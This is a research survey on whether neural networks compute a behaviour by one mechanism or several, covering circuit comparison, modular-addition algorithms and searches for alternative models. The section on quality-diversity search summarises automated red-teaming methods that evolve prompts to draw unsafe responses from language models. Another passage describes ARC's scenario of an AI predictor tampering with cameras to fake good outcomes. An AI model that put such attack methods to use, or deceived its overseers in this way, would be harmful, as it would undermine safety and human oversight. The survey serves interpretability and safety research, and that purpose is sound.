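If the models have different interpretations, each variant should be closer to its sibling, so both comparisons add 1 every time. Then *s*/*n* is 2 and the score, called congruity, is 0. If the interpretations are equivalent, a sibling should be closer about half the time, so *s*/*n* is about 1 and congruity is near 1.

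Sun and Toneva prove that equivalent interpretations must have implementations with similar representations, and that interpretations are equivalent if their implementations' representations are similar enough. Both results are relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva found that defining "same algorithm" without fixing a level leads to absurd results.

They first tested the method on known solutions to one task, deciding whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformer variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

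Earlier research found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for IOI and Pythia models use a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches the earlier research, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, so their representations could differ even if they used the same algorithm. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. Two cross-family pairings also scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

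In their third case study, they compared GPT-2's next-word prediction with its ability to name parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that predicting these tokens depends mostly on grammar.

The method could in principle compare two circuits inside one model by altering everything outside each circuit in turn. But it assumes that changes outside the circuit don't change the interpretation. If the model also uses a second circuit, some of those changes will disable the second one, and the variants will no longer represent everything the original model does.

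### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied case of a dispute over whether two networks use the same mechanism. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by *p*, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59 and argued that they had found two algorithms.

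Both algorithms place each number *a* on a circle at (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* sets the spacing. They differ in how they combine two points.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles, using the identity

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and the matching one for the sine. This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score

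*Q*(*c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It does this by doubling the angle, using the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*. Ordinary MLP neurons can compute absolute values, so the algorithm doesn't need multiplication. Its score is

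*Q*(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Because of the extra factor, the algorithm fails on numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where the factor is zero, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. When *p* is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

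Zhong and colleagues compared Model A, whose attention they fixed at a constant, with Model B, which had ordinary attention. They used four tests:

- **Gradients.** The midpoint treats both inputs alike, so a small change to either should affect a Pizza score in the same way. The average similarity of the two effects was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B.
- **Dependence on the difference.** They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. This measure, called distance irrelevance, is low for Pizza. It was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B.
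- **Fit.** With only one circle left in Model A, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%.
- **Isolating a circle.** With one circle left, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, while Model B's did not depend on *a* − *b*.

The fit is the least useful of these. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each algorithm and found that the functions used to describe either algorithm explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. Isolating a circle is more convincing because the two algorithms should give different results under that intervention.

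Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two designs. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and some in between may have used both. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran Pizza's MLP on every input, which confirmed that it doubles the angle but didn't show how.

### The case for one algorithm

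McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out a single algorithm. They model the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

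The networks do something similar but less exact. Neurons with a given spacing *k* respond to a set of candidate answers close together on that circle. Each set contains many candidates, but only the right answer scores well on all the circles. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and their trained networks followed that pattern.

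They accept that the details differ and that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. They compare the algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Their claim is about the whole network's strategy, while Zhong and colleagues were describing what happens on each circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, which does conflict with the original account. They argue that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice. In their model, a neuron in the first MLP layer receives

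cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the layer's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza midpoint. These sums fill a disc. If the offsets vary independently, the layer keeps both positions separately, and the possible pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock, which would keep only the angle of the sum.

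They trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Offsets were mostly equal or nearly equal under both kinds of attention, so the disc was the usual result. They also examined a Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues. For one of its circles, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and these formed the same disc as in a Pizza model.

The two kinds of network still aren't identical. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the gradient and distance measures over every input, the results for the two kinds of attention overlapped substantially, but a clear statistical difference remained, especially for gradients. Networks with ordinary attention also had a few neurons that responded directly to *a* + *b*, as the Clock requires.

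These few neurons might explain why Model B did not fail on nearly opposite pairs when it had one circle left. A network that relied only on the disc should fail on those pairs. Repeating the isolation test with the neurons ablated would show whether they prevent this failure.

The clearest difference was in the fourth design, an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. It formed a torus, and its activity hardly depended on *a* − *b*. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as the same solution, because every design turns a torus of input pairs into a circle of answers. But once the inputs are on circles, that just describes modular addition. Any network that does the task correctly fits it, so it can't distinguish one mechanism from another.

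Later results also show that the dependence on *a* − *b* varies between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derived a similar factor, cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2), for each neuron in a two-layer network, where a majority vote among many neurons compensates for those whose factor is small. In contrast, distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, so the right answer's score hardly depended on *a* − *b*.

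Each side is right at a different level. McCracken and colleagues correctly describe the overall strategy, which is to combine several circles that each narrow down the answer. Zhong and colleagues are right that networks differ in how they combine the two inputs on a circle, and that this changes which inputs get weak scores. But their description of ordinary-attention networks as pure Clocks looks wrong, because most of the first-layer neurons receive the same kind of input as in a Pizza network. Someone who claims that networks learn only one mechanism for modular addition therefore has to specify the level of description.

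### A test for a different mechanism

Two circuits have different mechanisms, at a given level of description, if some intervention at that level makes them behave differently in a way that their proposed algorithms predict. The test has four steps:

1. State what each circuit computes, including its intermediate values.
2. Find an input or an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results.
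3. Run it on both circuits and check that each follows its own algorithm's prediction.
4. Run the same test on a pair known to share a mechanism and a pair known not to.

Isolating one circle can separate Clock from Pizza, because only the Pizza algorithm should fail at particular values of *a* − *b*. At the level of McCracken and colleagues' strategy, a network using either algorithm should have several circles, each favouring a group of nearby answers. Testing for these features can't separate the two algorithms, so at that level they count as one mechanism.

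The test also gives the right answer in the XOR network, where accuracy doesn't help because every faithful circuit is always right. One example uses the inputs *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 1, for which the correct output is 1. In {*v*₂, *v*₄}, copying the value of *v*₂ from the second input into the run on the first changes the output to 0, because *v*₂ holds *x*₁. In {*v*₁}, no such swap can change the output, because the only node holds *x*₂, which is the same for both inputs, so the two circuits have different mechanisms. In {*v*₃, *v*₅}, swapping *v*₃ has the same effect as swapping *v*₂ in {*v*₂, *v*₄}, and every other swap matches too, so those two circuits share a mechanism.

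In a trained network, the intervention in step 3 can push the network into states that it never reaches in normal use, and a disagreement that appears only there may be weak evidence about how the network usually works. Repeating the test with another type of ablation, or with values taken from real inputs, reduces this risk. The test can't be applied to the two IOI sheaves yet, because Chen and colleagues reported which edges each sheaf contains but not what step 1 requires, an algorithm for each sheaf such that the two predict different answers.

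## Searching for inputs that make the model work differently

A single input that the model answers correctly by a different mechanism would refute the claim that it uses one mechanism for all relevant inputs. Researchers can't recognise such an input from the model's output, because both mechanisms produce the same answer.

### When two mechanisms give the same output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has studied this problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The paper considers an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show afterwards. A prediction can look good because people will be safe and well, or because the action includes altering the cameras to falsely show that people are fine. If different mechanisms inside the predictor produce these two kinds of prediction, we might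 be able to reject the second kind by examining those mechanisms.

ARC hoped to show that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. It knew of no counterexample, but guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

Its closest thing to a counterexample is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test *n*, we pick a smaller number *a* and divide *a*ⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes and most other numbers fail, but a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. A number with no repeated prime factors always passes if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10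 and 16 all divide 560.

In this case a better test exists. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Dividing 67² by 561 therefore also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 isn't prime.

ARC gives two reasons to doubt that such a test must always exist and be easy to find. First, the claim covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory and many other fields. Failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially while nobody can say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. Second, a method for telling mechanisms apart may be much harder to find than the mechanisms themselves. For example, training might produce Fermat's test, but ARC sees no obvious automatic way to get from there to the better test, which mathematicians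 lacked for many years.

If ARC's worry is right, a search could include an input that makes the model use a second mechanism and still not detect it. This matters most when a search finds nothing, since finding a difference requires only a method that works on the model being studied.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

Ordinary circuit discovery can hide even differences that are easy to detect. Many programs score how much each edge contributes on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the highest averages. They return one circuit even when the model processes some examples differently.

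Rai, Geva and Yao demonstrated this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks, including addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches a model with every edge ablated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

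They then ran the same program on an even mixture of the two tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the specialised circuit scored 0.60. Of its edges, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So it was mostly the two circuits merged, which one could not tell from its high faithfulness.

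Next, they looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then ran each circuit on a related variant and counted a failure if the circuit did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
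|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded when each direction is counted separately. One-way transfer is ambiguous because a circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. For example, the Llama circuit for adding three numbers also covered adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not cover adding three.

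The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms, but they aren't conclusive. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't cover the variation between circuits found from different samples of the same variant. Also, some entity-binding variants differ only in the object's position in the list. A model could use the same procedure for every position but carry it out through different edges.

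To fix this, they propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. For each example, they record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total contribution and compress that record to 20 numbers. They then group the examples with a standard clustering algorithm and run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2, this produced seven groups, each with examples from only one task. The circuits for one task's groups scored near zero on almost all examples of the other task, whereas circuits for randomly chosen groups worked on both. Two of the IOI groups consisted of prompts with letters in place of names, and the sequence-completion groups did not match the variants at all, so the seven groups don't necessarily correspond to seven mechanisms.

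Within single tasks, the grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. The circuits for the groups showed a clear division in four of these pairs and a weaker one in another. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than random, so it detects large differences much more reliably than small ones.

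### Prompt families in indirect object identification

Instead of averaging over a dataset, we can also trace a circuit for every prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by working out why each attention head attends where it does. A head's score for attending from token *d* to token *s* is

*x*_dᵀ Ω *x*_s = Σₖ σₖ (*x*_dᵀ *u*ₖ)(*v*ₖᵀ *x*_s)

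Here *x*_d and *x*_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits the score into terms, one for each pair of directions *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ that the head can read, with strength σₖ. The method considers every combination of an earlier component and one of these directions, and removes the most influential combinations until the head no longer attends to the token. The removed combinations, called signals, become edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the attention heads that sent them.

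Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, then grouped the prompts by how many signals their circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits split into a larger number of small families by wording.

The two GPT-2 families use many of the same components. Both use head 9 in layer 9, which copies a name into the answer, but the head receives very different signals in each family. When the right name comes second ("Jack and Kelly… Jack gave a basketball to"), four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9 attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. When the right name comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, so head 9 relies on more general signals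 about repeated structure.

Whether these are two mechanisms depends on the level of description. Both fit the algorithm from Wang and colleagues, which drops the repeated name and outputs the other one, but they use different signals to find the right name. Removing the "second item" signal from prompts of both kinds would test this, because it should impair the model much more when the right name comes second. The verbal labels are less reliable than the grouping, as only 63% of the GPT-2 signals passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal, so it can miss differences earlier in the computation.

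This result also matters for the IOI sheaves. Chen and colleagues used an equal mix of the two name orders, so each sheaf had to handle both. The sheaves they later found for each order separately, without the three-edge core, may answer by position alone. GPT-2 seems to use a positional cue for one of the orders, so a sheaf that relies on position could be closer to the model's normal computation than it first appeared.

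### Looking for the worst inputs

Franco and colleagues sorted prompts they had already written. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead looked for prompts on which a known circuit fails. They took published circuits for IOI, docstrings and completing a year. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts to test and 1,000 more to supply replacement values for everything outside the circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's for all one million pairs of test and replacement prompts.

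For IOI, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. In the worst case, the model continued "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight objects in the data. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but activate for romantic objects.

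However, the replacement values may explain part of this. In five of the ten worst cases, they came from the same prompt, in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. "Them" is a natural continuation of that sentence. When the replacement prompts had to mention the same object and place as the tested prompt, the average divergence fell to 0.59. Some serious failures remained, with the worst case still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

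Such a failure shows that the circuit leaves out something the model uses on that input. The missing parts could belong to the same mechanism, so the next step would be to find a circuit for the kiss prompts alone and compare it with the original.

We can also choose inputs on which the proposed algorithm should give the wrong answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes IOI prompts in which the right name appears three times and the wrong one twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name should fail on these prompts. If the model still answers correctly, we can conclude without comparing circuits that it must be using some other cue.

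Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common bad failures are, but only among the kinds of prompt it draws from. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples this takes. With 1,282 samples, we can be 95% sure that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. With 31,236, we can be 99.9% sure that the sample's 99.95th percentile is at least as high as the true 99.9th percentile. These bounds don't cover prompts that use an object outside the original eight or a new sentence structure.

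### Quality-diversity search over prompts

A search that goes beyond fixed templates has to generate new prompts. The best-developed methods for this come from red teaming, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model behave badly so that developers can fix the problem. Several of these methods use MAP-Elites or a similar algorithm to keep an archive of prompts that succeed in different ways.

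*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used an archive of prompts with two axes, risk category (the kind of harm involved) and attack style (the general way of asking). With ten values on each axis, the archive has 100 cells, each holding at most one prompt. At each step, the program takes a prompt from the archive and chooses a different cell. One language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, the target model responds, and a third model judges whether the response is less safe than the one from the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps the prompt that drew the less safe response.

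The main measurement was the share of archived prompts that produced unsafe responses. After 2,000 steps, it was about 92% for two Llama models and 98% for two others. The search did worse when it ignored earlier prompts or changed each prompt only within its own cell, so a prompt from one cell often helps find one for another.

The search chooses a cell first and relies on the rewriting model to follow instructions, instead of classifying the new prompt afterwards. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this avoids classifier errors and keeps the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. This approach also means that a cell's label records the instructions given to the rewriting model.

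Later archives changed the details more than the kind of axis:

- *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps the same two axes but stores several prompts in each cell.
- Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, also use risk category and attack style, but train several models to write prompts. They argue that measures based on word frequency or text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) can miss real differences in strategy. They report that their method covered 27.63% more of the possible combinations than earlier methods.
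- Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, uses three axes: the strategy, how the text is encoded, and the length of the prompt.
- Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, don't fix the cells in advance. Their program forms groups as it runs, using a distance that is 70% difference between prompt embeddings and 30% difference between the responses' scores on eight attributes such as toxicity.

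Shelar and Desell's approach can find groups that nobody thought to define. When they compared it with RainbowPlus, using 1,000 evaluations per run, their method found more separate clusters, but RainbowPlus found prompts that were more spread out in meaning.

Without a reward for diversity, variety can shrink as a search improves. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to write attacks and another to resist them, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 12 rounds, the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same goal had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its value before training in three runs. Over the same rounds, the share of goals for which the first attempt worked rose from almost nothing to between 58% and 85%.

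In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before declining. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. After a rough correction for length, the ratios were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava did not run a comparison with a fixed defender, so we can't tell how much the defender's adaptation contributed to the decline. Still, it would be risky to train a prompt writer only on success and then treat its output as a broad search.

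### What these archives leave out

All these axes describe the prompt, its topic or the response, rather than what happens inside the model. The same is true of *DeepHyperion* (2021), which applies MAP-Elites to the inputs of systems such as image classifiers, with features like how bold a handwritten digit is. Axes like these are reasonable for finding many kinds of failure, but they can't show whether the model computes its answers in more than one way.

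Suppose, for example, that an archive had one cell for each of the 15 IOI wordings. For GPT-2 small, the search could fill every cell with a prompt that puts the right name first, and all 15 prompts would probably belong to one of the two IOI families. The archive would look complete but contain no prompts from the other family. The same archive would work better for Pythia-160M, because that model's circuits depend on the wording. Nobody could have known which case applied without looking inside the models.

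*EliteReplay* (2026) comes closer because it indexes its archive by the approach a model takes to a problem. A labeller proposes approaches that could solve each question, and the search prompts a model for correct solutions that use the rarer ones. But the labels describe the written solutions. A model could produce two different written solutions through much the same internal computation, or use the same written approach through several different computations.

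### An archive indexed by internal computation

The missing step is to index prompts by the components that the model relies on to answer them. For a task such as IOI, the search could work like this:

```
archive ← a few ordinary prompts and their traces
repeat:
    x ← altered copy of a prompt in the archive
    if x is not an example of the task, or the model gets x wrong:
        discard x
    otherwise:
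        t ← the components and signals the model relies on for x
        if t is far from every trace in the archive: add x and t
        else if the model is more confident on x than on the
                prompt with the nearest trace: replace that prompt
```

The methods needed for this search already exist. Rainbow Teaming shows how to alter prompts. Rai and colleagues show how to obtain a trace for a single prompt, as do Franco and colleagues, whose method needs only one run of the model per prompt. This makes collecting thousands of traces practical, at least for small models.

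If the task is defined too loosely, the search will find prompts outside it. For example, a prompt that just repeats "Mary" many times would also make the model continue with "Mary", but by a mechanism that has nothing to do with indirect objects. The threshold for "far" should be larger than the usual distance between traces of prompts that differ only in the names. The trace should include signals as well as components, because an archive that recorded only which heads took part could miss the different signals that reach head 9.

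This search would have to measure each prompt's trace after the prompt was written, because nobody knows how to write a prompt that makes a model rely on a particular head. Rainbow Teaming, by contrast, can choose a cell and ask a language model to write a prompt for it. Any two prompts with distant traces would be candidates for using different mechanisms, but researchers would still have to find an intervention that separates the two.

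No published work seems to have built such an archive. The closest research is on neuron coverage, a method from software testing. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input, and testers try to cover as many neurons as possible. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several versions on transformers. Coverage usually rose with the variety of the test inputs, in 26 of 33 configurations by one measure and 30 by another. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, and using coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial inputs by less than 5%.

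Neuron coverage differs from the proposed archive in two ways, so these weak results don't show that the archive would fail. Coverage records whether a neuron was active, while building the archive requires knowing whether the answer depended on that neuron. Coverage also gives one total for a whole set of inputs instead of keeping separate examples of each pattern. In other related work, *NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses safety-related neurons to guide a search over prompts.

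Even a good archive of this kind would miss the sort of difference that worries ARC. Fermat's test does almost exactly the same multiplications for the prime 563 and the Carmichael number 561, and both pass. A trace of which steps the program used would look nearly the same for both numbers, although they pass for different reasons.

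## Training other models that behave the same and compute differently

The broadest single-mechanism claim covers every model that anyone could train to show a behaviour, so training a second model that computes the behaviour differently can refute it. Researchers have more freedom here than when they search an existing model for a second circuit, because they can change how they train the new model.

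### The Rashomon set

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman described this as the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models *F* and an average error *L*, the Rashomon set is

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε }

where *f*₀ is the best model in the class and ε is a small margin. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a close variant that includes every model with an error of at most ε.

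Accurate models must nearly agree on inputs like the training data. If two classifiers are each wrong on at most 1% of inputs, they can give different answers on at most 2%, so more testing on similar data barely helps us choose between them. Data that leave this choice open are underspecified. In an example from Lee and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could recognise the animal and another the background. Both would be right on photographs like these, but the second would label a cow in a desert as a camel. Similarly, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

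The definition of the Rashomon set doesn't require its members to use different mechanisms, so two members can be the same network with its neurons in a different order. Whether the animal and background classifiers refute a single-mechanism claim also depends on what we count as the behaviour. They refute it if the behaviour is labelling photographs like those in the training set, which both do by different mechanisms, but not if it is labelling cows and camels in any setting, which the background classifier doesn't do.

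### Find-another-explanation

An early method for searching this set deliberately comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They train one classifier, find the parts of the input it is most sensitive to, and then train another with a penalty for being sensitive to those parts. The loss is

*L* = −Σₙ log *p*ₙ(*y*ₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₙ(*k*) )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

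Here *p*ₙ(*k*) is the probability that the model gives to class *k* on example *n*, and *y*ₙ is the right class. The first term rewards right answers, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The middle term contains a mask *A*, which is 1 wherever input feature *j* of example *n* is off limits and 0 elsewhere. It penalises the model if a small change to a masked feature would change its log probabilities. The mask grows with each new model:

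```
A ← all zeros
repeat:
    train a new model to minimise L
    for each example n and input feature j:
        if the model's gradient there is at least c times
                the largest gradient: A[n, j] ← 1
```

Ross and colleagues often set *c* to 0.67, which typically marked 2% to 5% of the gradient components.

The method was tested on images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top middle pixels.

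With no penalty, the network learned the corner rule on every random restart. The corner rule may be easier because four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways. With λ₁ at 1,000 and the first model's pixels masked, the second model learned the top-middle rule. For the third model, Ross and colleagues masked both sets of pixels and raised λ₁ to a million. Its accuracy fell to chance and its gradients were mostly noise.

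The method found an alternative that restarts had missed. When Ross and colleagues varied the penalty and the number of masked examples, they also found that the network used a mixture of the two rules across a wide range of settings. If the penalty is too weak, a search could return such a mixture as a new solution.

### When to stop searching

Ross and colleagues propose stopping when accuracy falls, when the gradients stop changing, or when they change only after a large increase in λ₁. They write that at that point "we have spanned the space of possible models", which is much too strong as a general rule.

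The penalty itself can cause the fall in accuracy. Ross and colleagues warn that if λ₁ is too large, the term for right answers becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. They acknowledge that the third model's accuracy may therefore be misleading. They designed the images, so we know there was no third rule. On natural data, the same result could mean either that no third rule exists or that the penalty prevented the network from learning one.

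The mask also blocks any rule that relies on pixels an earlier model used, even if the rule uses them differently. For example, a network could check the corner rule by comparing the first corner with each of the other three, or by comparing neighbouring corners around the square. Both procedures depend on the same four pixels, so the method would find at most one. It would also find at most one of the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition, because each needs both of the numbers being added.

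Sensitivity also doesn't fully show which features a model uses. The gradient can be close to zero when a model is very confident, even for a feature it relies on. And because the penalty only discourages the use of masked features, a later model can return to them. This happened when Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. The first network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. The second ignored the patch and reached the normal test accuracy of about 96%, but by the last round some models were using the patch again.

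### Rewarding different predictions

Two methods from 2022 compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. Both use unlabelled data on which the competing rules would give different answers, such as photographs of cows in deserts.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, while a penalty discourages the heads from giving related answers on the unlabelled data:

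Σᵢ errorᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*ŷ*ᵢ ; *ŷ*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( *p*(*ŷ*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*y*) )

The mutual information *I* measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. The last term discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything. Lee and colleagues chose to penalise mutual information because rewarding disagreement could produce a head that reverses another's answers while relying on the same features. Reversed answers have high mutual information, so the penalty discourages them too.

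Statistically independent predictions can still depend on the same features. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent fair coin flips, then *x*₁ and *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ are statistically independent, but both depend on *x*₁.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis by training it on photographs of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. An ordinary pair of networks scored 34.8%, while DivDis with two heads scored 82.4% after using 16 labelled examples to choose the better head.

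The same experiment included Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty, which scored 33.4%. This score may understate how well the method works, because Lee and colleagues used their own implementation with only two networks, and Teney and colleagues had needed much larger sets to find the harder features. In September 2022, Teney and colleagues added a note to their paper about an extension that needs fewer models.

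The other method, D-BAT, comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. They found joint training unstable, so they train one model normally and then train a second with a penalty for agreeing with it on the unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty on each example is

−log( *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for each class. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew one at random from its own probabilities.

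This is close to the plain disagreement that Lee and colleagues warn about. A second model could reduce the penalty by learning to recognise the unlabelled data and reversing the first model's answers there. With only two labels, three models can't all disagree with one another on the same example, so the penalty also becomes less useful as more models are added.

Pagliardini and colleagues also object that Teney and colleagues' method relies on a fixed, pretrained encoder, which turns each image into a list of features before the models see it. If the encoder has discarded a feature, no later model can use it. D-BAT trains each model in full to avoid this.

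Both methods are suited to finding classifiers that will still work when conditions change. But they only reward models for giving different answers on some inputs, so they can't search for a model that behaves the same on every input and computes differently. Lee and colleagues explicitly define two models as equivalent if their predictions match on all the unlabelled examples.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

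A clearer case of matched behaviour comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and we can draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture too.

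In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

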